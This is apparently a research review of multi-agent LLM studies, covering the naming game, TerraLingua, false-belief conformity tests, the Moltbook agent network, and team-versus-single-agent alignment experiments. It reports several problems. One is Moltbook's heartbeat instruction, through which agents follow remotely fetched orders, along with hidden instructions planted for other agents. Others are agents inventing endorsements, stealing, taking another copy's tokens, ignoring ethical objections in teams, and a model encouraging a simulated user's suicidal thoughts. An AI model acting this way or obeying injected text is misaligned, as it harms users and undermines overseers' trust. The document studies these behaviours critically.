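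Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last name that matched, so agreement would be mechanical. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that keeping a name can hinder agreement across the group. Their original measurements seem to me a better answer, because they show that Llama 3.1 agents didn't just hold on to the last match. When an agent had matched on M and then met a partner who said Q, it switched to Q 84% of the time.

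The agents departed from game theory in other ways too. According to the supplement to the original paper, they often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. A model that was only reciting the recommended strategy would have no reason to do this, since both players always gain or lose the same amount.

However, both sides rely on what models say about the game, and a model can recognise a game without using that knowledge. The original study used a game with equivalent names partly because of the general concern. It also reports that in informal tests of another well-known game, the ultimatum game, most models said they based their choices on the published literature.

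The remaining objection is that the agents learned from training to repeat what works and to adapt to others. But people bring such knowledge with them too, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students reached the textbook outcome more often than others. The programs with fixed rules also converge in much the same way as the language models, so the fact that a group agrees reveals little about language models. The name it picks is more informative, because it varies between models and textbooks don't recommend M over Q.

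### Notes that outlive their writers

In the naming game, an agent can influence the group only through its next choice. Agents in lasting environments also leave text behind, which others may read much later. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tests the effect of this text by hiding it from the agents in some runs.

Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid, all using the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They search for food, send messages to nearby agents, give or steal energy, and produce offspring that inherit a slightly altered personality. They can also write notes, which the study calls artefacts, and leave them on the grid. An agent that reaches a square with a note reads it and can edit, take or destroy it.

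An agent lives for at most 100 steps and has only a short private memory, while a run can last 3,000 steps. The standard runs lasted 1,671 steps on average, or more than 16 full lifetimes. Any custom that survived that long had to pass from one agent to another, unless new agents kept reinventing it.

In the runs with hidden notes, agents could still write but never saw what anyone had written. The researchers ran each condition five times.

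| Measure (average) | Notes visible | Notes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 1,671 steps | 2,251 steps |
| Notes per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |
| Complexity of the notes | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When notes were visible, agents wrote more and built much longer chains of notes on earlier notes, with the longest chain in a run averaging 175 links. When notes were hidden, the chains stayed short and the groups split into more and smaller communities. But the groups with hidden notes survived longer, so the shared texts didn't help the agents stay alive. The researchers suspect that having less to read made the agents' decisions easier. This explanation fits another result: runs lasted only 755 steps when agents could see their last 20 steps instead of one.

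A typical chain begins with greetings and offers to cooperate, which turn into a project for sharing energy and later a formal protocol. One late sequence resembles a political dispute. It includes a note ordering all beings to report to a certain square, several manifestos calling for independence from such mandates, and another note threatening to destroy unauthorised collaboration. A rule announced in a note becomes a convention only if the agents act on it, for example by walking to that square more often than before.

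Most notes contained little that was new, and only about 0.4% of those in the standard runs scored above 3 out of 5 for novelty. Agents may have been copying each other, but they all ran on the same model, and a model that tends to propose collaboration wikis will do so repeatedly even without copying. The researchers used Claude models to judge which notes had influenced which. They could test how often these judges mistake a shared habit for influence by mixing in notes from a separate run. If the judges linked notes from different runs, some of the 175 links would be doubtful.

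*TerraLingua* also finds that about 41% of the agents in a community read a given note from that community, compared with 6% of outsiders. The researchers take this as a sign that groups develop their own collective memory. But some of the difference follows from the study's definition of a community, which groups together agents that meet, talk, exchange notes or are related. Agents that spend time in the same place will naturally come across the same notes.

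Surprisingly, the Claude judges recorded more norms per community in the runs with hidden notes than in any other condition, so messages alone were enough to establish them. The researchers think these norms don't last. That is plausible, but counting norms doesn't show how long each one survives. To test it, they could pick a norm from the messages and check whether agents still follow it 100 steps later, when every agent alive at the time of those messages has died.

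### False claims that agents adopt from a group

With M and Q, an agent loses nothing by going along with the others, because both names are equally good. On a factual question, going along can make it wrong. In the AI Village, every agent believed in a contact list that didn't exist, but nobody had asked each of them about it separately beforehand. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) included this step in its tests of the Mandela effect, which is named after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

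The researchers gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read a discussion in which other agents supported a false answer, and answered again. In some tests it gave its second answer immediately. In others, the researchers had the discussion summarised and gave the model only the summary in a new conversation, much as an agent with a memory file would receive it.

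In the plain kind of group, the agents agreed on the false answer and offered misleading evidence. In the other kind, five agents had different roles: one introduced the error, one added invented details, one claimed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

The table gives the share of questions that a model had answered correctly alone and then got wrong after the discussion.

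| Model | Errors when alone | Plain group, immediately | Plain group, from summary | Group with roles, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% | 85% | 99% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 held up best, but both still gave up many correct answers. Knowing more didn't reliably protect a model. Qwen3-235B made far fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B when alone but was slightly easier to mislead in the plain group. Most models recovered somewhat when they saw only a summary. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary, perhaps because the summary presented the false answer as settled and left out the discussion that might have raised doubts.

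The table omits the tests that combined roles with a summary because their published figures contradict each other. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong alone and reportedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers in these tests. Its error rate should therefore be at most about 19%, but the paper gives 39.3%. The figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues cite the 1.7% as evidence that GPT-5 corrects itself over time, but the plain group is better evidence for this because its figures are at least consistent.

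Much of this damage comes from reading one confident false statement, which can also happen in a one-on-one chat. In tests with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single other agent overturned about 37% of correct answers, and seven agents overturned about 56%.

Larger groups weren't always more persuasive. When the agents had roles, their influence peaked at six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, coordinated group makes the model suspicious. A longer discussion may also give the model useful information. If the agents' elaborate arguments for an option make it look doubtful, the model can rule that option out even if it couldn't otherwise answer the question. Asking the model to rate the other speakers' honesty before it answers would help show whether suspicion is the reason.

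The researchers planted every false claim, so the experiment measures how readily a model adopts an error, not how often a group produces one on its own. The questions also have a fixed set of answers, while agents in a long-running chat can check a file, ask for a source or change the subject.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering the others' claims, the plain group overturned 18% of its correct answers instead of 46%. Training also worked, but it was easy to overdo. A Llama 3 model trained only on examples of resisting false claims also rejected correct ones. When other agents confirmed answers it had got right alone, it abandoned 38.5% of them. Adding examples in which the group's advice was good reduced this to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most of the false claims.

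## Moltbook: a social network for AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like the forum Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. Officially, people can only read. Unlike the agents in the naming games, those on Moltbook belong to thousands of people, who decide in private what to tell them. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February.

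Posts about a new religion and the end of humanity made the site famous within days. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argued, mainly from when the accounts posted, that people were behind most of these posts. This may be partly right, but the timing method would also classify an agent that always posted exactly on schedule as human-influenced.

### How an agent takes part

An owner signs an agent up by telling it to read Moltbook's instructions. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the agent then registers and receives an access key and a link. The owner uses the link to claim the account, confirms an email address and posts a code on X. After that, the agent can post by sending text to the site's API.

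Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies. Four text files shape what an agent does:

| File | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The owner | The persona, including tone, interests and limits |
| SKILL.md | Moltbook | How to use the site, with suggested topics |
| HEARTBEAT.md | The owner, often with lines from Moltbook | What to do at each check-in |
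| MEMORY.md | The agent or its owner | What carries over between sessions |

A heartbeat is a periodic check-in, when the scaffold wakes the agent. The computer scientist Simon Willison reproduced Moltbook's original heartbeat instruction. If four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a page from Moltbook, follow the instructions on it, and record the time in memory. Willison warned that anyone who took over the site could give new orders to every agent that followed the heartbeat instruction. A later copy on ClawHub, a site that hosts such instruction files, shortens the interval to 30 minutes.

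Glama's *Moltbook* lists the steps of a check-in, which include reading private messages and the feed, voting and commenting. The agent should consider posting if its last post is more than a day old. It can therefore complete many check-ins without posting.

Owners choose the agent's model, write its persona, set its schedule, and can edit its memory or tell it what to post at any moment. In the site's first days, they could also post without the agent, because anyone with its key could post in its name. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that a Moltbook agent is closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor. That description fits an agent with a page of strict posting rules better than one whose owner wrote two vague lines, and readers of the site can't tell which kind wrote a post.

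### What observers first claimed

By 6 February, the headline of *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) described agents as founding a religion and plotting to overthrow humans. The religion was Crustafarianism, a joke on the lobster theme of Moltbook and OpenClaw, and its founding post advertised 63 vacant seats for prophets. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* mentions a thread called "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", which included a complaint that humans had used agents "as slaves". Other posts discussed private languages that people couldn't read. Elon Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity".

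Some of the evidence was fake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several popular screenshots showed posts that came from marketing accounts run by people or had never been on the site.

Agents also often called their owners "my human". Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the phrase in 9.4% of messages and considered it without parallel on human social media. Rather than developing the phrase together, every agent could have picked it up while signing up, before reading any posts. The copy of the instructions on ClawHub tells the agent to send a link to "your human", and one of Moltbook's suggested topics was something "you helped your human with today".

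### Many comments, few conversations

Holtz examined the first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Posts received about eight comments each on average, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. The average depth of a comment was 1.07, so nearly all of them replied directly to a post. About a third of all messages (34.1%) were exact copies of viral templates. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate among posts from the first twelve days, 32.9% of which had the same title and text as another post.

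The scaffold makes short exchanges likely. An agent that wakes every four hours finds a feed full of new posts, and whatever it commented on last time has probably dropped out of view. Moltbook now recommends that agents check their notifications and answer comments at every visit. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July, still finds mostly one-way exchanges and far fewer mutual ones than on Reddit.

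It is less certain how rarely agents returned each other's comments. Holtz puts reciprocity, the share of links between agents that go both ways, at 0.197, while Li puts it at 0.011. Li's data cover a longer period but include only 11.6% of its comments, and 39% of those lack an author's name. A link counts as mutual only if the data contain both comments, so these gaps lower Li's figure. Holtz's figure is probably more accurate for Moltbook's early days.

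Li also reports that human influence fades within a reply chain, with a "half-life" of 0.58 replies. The main evidence is message length. In threads started by supposedly human-influenced accounts, messages shrink from 119 words in the post to 65 and then 16 in the replies, while in other threads they go from 67 to 68 to 38. This shows that long posts get short replies, but it is weak evidence about whose ideas persist. A better measure would be whether the replies still discuss the post's topic.

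### Whether the agents changed each other

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether agents on Moltbook become more alike through contact. It found that they showed strong individual inertia and adapted to each other very little, according to the summary in *Got a Secret?* (2026). *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) also describes minimal evidence of social learning, despite dense interaction.

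Submolts differ in language, but *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to agents joining communities that already suit them. For example, an agent whose owner made it a cryptocurrency enthusiast will post in a cryptocurrency submolt and sound like the other agents there from the first day. To tell whether behaviour spreads between agents, a researcher has to follow the same agent over time and check whether it becomes more like the community after joining.

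Groups of models do adapt to each other in the naming games, where they earn points for it. On Moltbook, agents get no comparable reward for matching each other, most comments get no answer, and each agent receives the same persona file again in every session. A worthwhile experiment would test whether agents adapt more when their memory files record what others wrote.

Zerhoudi and colleagues present some evidence of spread. They tracked mentions of 47 capabilities, such as using GitHub or trading, and modelled them like an epidemic. For dual-use capabilities, which can serve harmless or harmful ends, they report a reproduction number of 3.53, well above that of seasonal flu. But their formula is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned the capability. The 3.53 is therefore just another way to express the fact that 71.7% of the agents that mentioned any capability mentioned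 a dual-use one. As they acknowledge, the formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent mentions the capability.

In their second, more informative test, they shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times and compared the results with the real order. Mentions of harmless and dual-use capabilities followed a pattern over time that rarely appeared in the shuffled data, while mentions of risky ones, such as exploits, did not. Agents may have picked up the topics from each other, or many owners may have reacted to the same news.

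### Separating prompted posts from scheduled ones

People wrote in the Act I channel under their own names, but on Moltbook a person's words appear under an agent's name. Li tried to detect these human-written posts by their timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas its owner can prompt it at any time.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had the five posts the method requires. Among these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

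*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that regular timing suggests an agent, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week. It does not accept that irregular timing suggests a person, because irregular timing has many other causes, such as a mention by another agent, a retry after an error, or a closed laptop. An agent can also check in without posting.

If an agent posts at only a random fraction p of its check-ins, the coefficient is √(1 − p). The table applies this formula to agents that nobody prompts and that wake exactly every four hours.

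| What the self-scheduled agent does | Coefficient | Li's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every check-in | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at half of its check-ins | 0.71 | In between |
| Posts at a quarter of its check-ins | 0.87 | In between |
| Posts at every check-in for two weeks, except during a 68-hour shutdown | 1.56 | Human-influenced |

The last row describes what happened on Moltbook, where a security breach took the site offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times in the paper are 68 hours apart. In describing the calculation, Li doesn't mention leaving this gap out. If Li kept it in, even an agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight would count as human-influenced. Even with a 44-hour gap, the coefficient would be 1.02.

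Missing data would have a similar effect, because each missing post leaves a longer gap in an otherwise regular series. Li describes the collection of 226,938 posts up to 10 February as complete, but Zerhoudi and colleagues put the total at about 717,500 by 8 February.

Li's main check on the method also uses the shutdown. Moltbook had reset all access keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall (or 54.8%, as given elsewhere in the paper). Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But accounts that were active before the shutdown have the long gap in their records, which makes their posting look irregular, and they were probably the quickest to return. The gap alone could therefore explain the result. The paper also contradicts Li's conclusion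 by attributing a high share of regular accounts on 3–6 February to self-scheduled agents resuming before their owners re-engaged.

That share was 47.9%, then 39.3% on 7–10 February. Both are far above the 15.3% for the whole fortnight, as one would expect if the shutdown gap distorts the longer record. The gap can't be the only cause, because only 9.2% of accounts were regular in the days before the shutdown. Owners may well have been prompting their agents more while the site was new and exciting.

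Other studies give further reasons to doubt that irregular timing is a sign of human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) measured the 100 most active accounts near the end of its data and found 99 of them irregular, although many acted more than once a minute, and one had 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. It counted comments, which Li excluded, as well as posts, so the comparison isn't exact. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that accounts with well-verified owners posted less regularly than others and described their timing as more spontaneous, whereas Li would read the same pattern as a sign of human involvement.

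A regular schedule doesn't make an agent autonomous either, since an owner can schedule advertisements. Li found no relation between how regularly an account posted and whether its posts looked promotional. The supposedly autonomous accounts also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while one post per four-hour check-in would give at most six, so many of them were evidently on some other schedule. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure but treats regular timing only as a sign of automation, which is the safer reading.

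### Where the famous themes came from

Li applied the same classification to the account that first posted about each of six famous themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably human |
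| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Unclear |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started themes could be classified, and 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. All the accounts that started themes posted before the shutdown, so any that continued afterwards would look irregular for that reason alone.

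The falling shares are weak evidence too, because jokes and fads fade without anyone withdrawing support. The search terms for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may have had little to do with the later ones.

People had the means and the motive to stage some of this, since the accounts were openly accessible and a cryptocurrency had risen by 1,800% on the excitement. But the agents could have written about consciousness without a person directing them, as copies of Claude Opus 4 usually did in self-play. A language model could also easily have come up with a lobster religion as a joke, because the site's name refers to molting, which lobsters do.

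Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no method can determine who was behind a single post. For any post an agent might write unprompted, its owner could have written a private instruction that produces the same text at the same time. They make an exception for a reply that follows a surprising event too quickly for a person to have typed an instruction, but a slower reply leaves the question open.

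Comments occasionally reveal how an agent produced them. In a sample of comments on popular posts, Exame found 651 with what looked like leaked instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment. This text doesn't show whether the owner or the scaffold wrote the instruction.

Researchers can avoid the problem by bringing their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used agents with known models and persona files, and woke each one every 20 minutes for about 400 sessions in a week. Some sessions hit technical limits and the researchers restarted them by hand, so even these agents didn't run exactly on schedule. Researchers could test whether the timing method works by prompting half of such a group of agents at random moments and counting how many agents the method classifies correctly.

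### How many accounts one person could control

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. Its records linked the 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents per account. The site didn't limit registrations, so one owner could create any number of agents with a simple script. Most of the agents were probably inactive, since Li's data contain fewer than 56,000 accounts that posted or commented.

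A few active accounts wrote much of the content. Four of them wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all those Li collected up to 5 February, and posted nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. The timing makes this likely, but their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li concedes that there may have been several operators.

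Coordination like this affects what others see. *MoltGraph* (2026) detected bursts of coordinated activity around single posts. The bursts lasted about four minutes on average, and the posts drew roughly six times as much early engagement as comparable ones. *When Agents Talk* also documents people who bypassed the checks on agents to spread spam and hidden instructions meant for other agents.

Moltbook has since added a puzzle that language models solve easily but people solve slowly, but an owner can have a model solve it and then post anything. On 1 October 2026, the site listed 2.92 million agents, of which 214,000 had a verified owner. Exame found that ten accounts had written 52% of the posts in its sample from June to September, up from 6% in the early weeks. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit is one every 30 minutes.

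The topics had also changed. Posts with terms for consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of Exame's samples, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Half the posts came from ten accounts, so the change could reflect the interests of a few owners. Researchers could partly correct for that by counting each owner once, since each agent's profile shows who owns it.

### Moltbook as a research site

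No laboratory has run anything as large or as varied as Moltbook. Thousands of people have set up agents with their own personas, schedules and memory files, and some of these agents have been interacting with strangers for months. A pattern that appears across thousands of owners' agents is unlikely to come from one odd memory file, as a pattern in the AI Village could. For example, several research groups independently found that threads were shallow, and this pattern lasted from January to July.

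The same variety makes it hard to explain any pattern. The public data don't reliably show which model wrote a post or what prompt it received, and an owner can change both at any time. There is also no control in which the same agents run alone. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) could not confirm that the accounts it studied were non-human. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) offers its data for studying norms that develop "without human intervention", yet it attributes a daytime rise in posting to the time zones of the people who start the agents.

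A few very active accounts can skew comparisons with Reddit, so *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) gave each author equal weight. Moltbook comments used fewer emotional words than Reddit comments, and this correction increased the difference from 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Prolific accounts therefore don't explain the difference, but the models, their prompts or the site still could.

Researchers who bring their own agents could add the missing control by running two agents with the same model and persona. One would read the feed before posting, while the other would see only the submolt's topic. If their posts were as similar to each other after a month as they were at the start, the community would have had little influence. The comparison wouldn't depend on identifying the other accounts on the site.

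### Ownership and access to the data

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hired both founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, and didn't disclose the price. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that Meta executive Vishal Shah said existing users could stay for now and praised the site as a registry that ties agents to human owners. New terms published within days make owners fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

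Researchers can still get the data. Exame collected 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments through the public interface on 1 October, more than six months after the purchase, though it couldn't retrieve some long threads in full. The site's limits on requests can make access slow. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, planned to collect 10,000 posts but got 3,050 because of these limits.

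Existing collections avoid this problem. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares several, most of which cover only the first two weeks. The Observatory Archive also includes later posts and sorts its files by date, so researchers can compare the site before and after the purchase. Because Shah left open how long the current arrangement will last, anyone planning a long study would be wise to keep a copy.

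## What group conversations show that one-on-one chats miss

Like Moltbook, most of the other cases lack a solo control, so they are hard to compare with one-on-one chats. If a model exaggerates in a group, one-on-one chats would miss this only if the model exaggerates less in them.

The cases suggest five effects that one-on-one chats might miss. The ratings in the table depend mainly on whether anyone has compared the group with the same model on its own.

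| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Comparison without the group | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model behaves differently depending on its companions | Emergence World, mixed play, tests of teams | AI Village's solo runs, for effectiveness only | Yes, in the tests of teams | Strong, but the direction varies |
| Habits spread between models | Mixed play, AI Village, Act I | Moltbook | Self-play, for mixed play only | Strong for style, weak for conduct |
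| Agents take agreement as evidence | AI Village, tests of the Mandela effect | The same tests with nine or more agents | Yes, each model first answered alone | Strong for planted claims |
| Accumulated memory shapes character | AI Village | None of the cases tests it | None | Moderate, and a group may not be necessary |
| Agents identify with a group | Act I, a few texts from AI Village | Tests of teams, indirectly | None | Weak |

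### The same model alone and in a team

The most direct comparisons come from outside the seven cases. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and had to write a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis or which news articles to recommend.

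Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single agent did, but scored lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the single agent also received a list of the team's roles, such as cost analyst and communications director, and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing. Mentioning these roles in the prompt therefore can't alone explain the difference.

Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the single agents' lead in ethics scores fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

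In the transcripts, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored them and then left them out of later emails, which can't happen in a one-on-one chat. The objecting agents behaved as their developer would want, but their objections had little effect on the final proposal.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos Preview. On the news task, they recommended only 3 points more misinformation. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap between teams and a single model was about 1 point on sepsis and at least 12 on news. A model's good behaviour in one team evidently doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

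The sepsis task asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis. Some teams may have put the budget first. That would still be an effect of the team, but it would mean that the team chose differently between two conflicting instructions rather than failed to follow them.

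Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, where agents in a team leave problems with the whole system to somebody else. They recorded whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap, but testing and noticing account for only about 30%, so most of the explanation depends on attempted fixes. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to conclude that agents hadn't tried to fix the harm in runs that ended badly. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

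The gap also seems to come more from dividing up the work than from conversation. In the standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message each other. Adding a group chat raised the average sepsis score by 12.5 points, about half of the 24.1 points that separated the team from a single agent. This gain could be due to chance, and the chat didn't reliably help on the news task. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document for everybody.

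### Where the cases disagree about companions

In Emergence World, Claude's agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but one of the two in the mixed town stole. Grok's agents committed far fewer violations in the mixed town than in their own. Claude's good behaviour in its own town also didn't predict honesty in the AI Village, where Claude agents invented endorsements. Other models can evidently make a model's behaviour better or worse, and a run with only one model doesn't show which to expect.

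Tests of newer models don't settle the question either. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed for consulting and sepsis but stayed the same for news. Srinivasan and colleagues then found a 35-point gap on sepsis for Opus 4.6, the next version, but they organised their teams differently, so the new model may not be the cause. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. However, GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when working alone, and GPT-5 mini often couldn't send emails in the required format.

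The evidence also conflicts on whether a group gets more done. Tekofsky reports that a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole AI Village, whereas teams of Opus 4.1 clearly beat single agents on business goals. This may depend on the model. With Opus 4.5, the teams' advantage on business goals in consulting shrank from 0.55 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the Village's result. The Village's solo runs aren't evidence against groups affecting an agent's character, because a lone agent can achieve as much as a group and still behave differently.

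The way a group chat is set up can affect how models behave even when the models in it stay the same. In September 2026 the blogger snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, described giving five copies of GPT-5.6 a limited allowance of output text and a common pool to draw from. In one setup, the copies left each other notes and tried to cooperate. In another, they had to sign every message in a single shared file, and one took 1,750 tokens of another's allowance. The second group also started with 2,000 tokens each instead of 5,000, so scarcity may explain the theft better than the signatures do. This is an anecdote, but the experiment would be inexpensive to repeat, changing one condition at a time.

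### What spreads, and how far

Mixed play has the best baseline for studying how habits spread, because researchers know how each model debates a copy of itself. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the self-play debates with different random seeds, and these ended similarly. A model's movement towards its partner is therefore less likely to be only random variation, though it still could be.

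On Moltbook, by contrast, agents hardly seem to adapt to each other. The two results are compatible if behaviour spreads more when other models have written more of a model's context. In a debate, the partner writes half the messages, while most comments on Moltbook get no reply. A researcher could test this by varying how much of a conversation another model writes while keeping the total length the same.

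The evidence that agents imitate each other is weaker for conduct than for style. Provocation explains the Claude agent's thefts at least as well as imitation does, and the Claude agents in the Village exaggerated even when nobody had set an example. The clearest case of something harmful spreading involves a belief. According to Tekofsky, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers.

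Researchers can observe all of this without a group. Tian's takeover experiments measured the transfer of style by giving a model a history written by another model, and a user could paste such a history into a private chat. A group is useful for finding out how often such text appears in a model's context when nobody has selected it.

### Agreement, memory and identity

The tests by Xu and colleagues provide the best control for the claim about agreement, because each model answered alone before it read the group's false claims. A single other agent had about two-thirds of the effect of seven, so most of the effect doesn't require a group. A user in a one-on-one chat could just as well make the false claims.

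Agreement can also mislead agents that reach the right answer. Kozobarich describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity, but they treated their agreement as a second confirmation. They would have passed a test that scored only the outcome, because the flaw is visible only in their conversation. It would matter if the shared sign were false the next time.

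However, the majority doesn't always win. In the Village's egg game, one agent's confident denial outweighed accurate logs that several others had seen. So the underlying problem may be that agents give too much weight to confident statements, and they see more of these when many agents agree.

Memory is probably the effect that depends least on other agents. An agent working alone that blamed its interface for every missed click would still fill its memory file with those complaints. A group adds other agents' claims to the file, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5's version of a charity's rejection ended up in Opus 4.1's notes. To separate the effects of memory from those of the model, a researcher could swap the files of two agents that run on different models. If Claude began to show Gemini's despair after receiving its file, the notes would be the cause.

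The evidence for group identity is the weakest. It consists mostly of messages in which agents describe themselves as one being or appeal to a common history, and models can write such messages without any lasting identification with the group. The tests of teams offer indirect evidence from behaviour. An agent that identified with its team should treat the team's failures as its own, but the Claude agents tended to keep to their own parts of the work, even when they saw harm that a single agent would have tried to fix. This doesn't refute the claim, since they may just have been following instructions to complete those parts, but it does suggest that agents can write "we" without taking responsibility for the group.

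### Persona drift with a single user

Persona drift doesn't require a group either. To measure drift along the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The three openly available models they tested mostly stayed close to their assistant persona in coding and writing conversations. The models drifted away from that persona when the user talked about emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

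The wording of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the assistant persona, but only about 10% of the change from the model's previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that how close the model is to the persona depends more on what the user has just written than on how close it was before. If this also holds in groups, a request for a checklist should bring a drifting model back quickly. Two copies of Claude without a task rarely make such requests of each other, which would help explain why their conversations keep going in the same direction.

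It also suggests that lasting characters in the AI Village depend on their memory files, since the scaffold includes the file in every prompt. But 15 turns is short compared with months, and a long history might have more influence than these conversations could show.

Each conversation in this experiment was between two models, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the human user. People checked that the transcripts read naturally. The distinction between one-on-one tests and multi-model chat environments is therefore less clear than it seems.

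### Automated auditors as a cheaper alternative

The same arrangement is the basis of Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how an audit works:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the target model calls.
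3. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another one.
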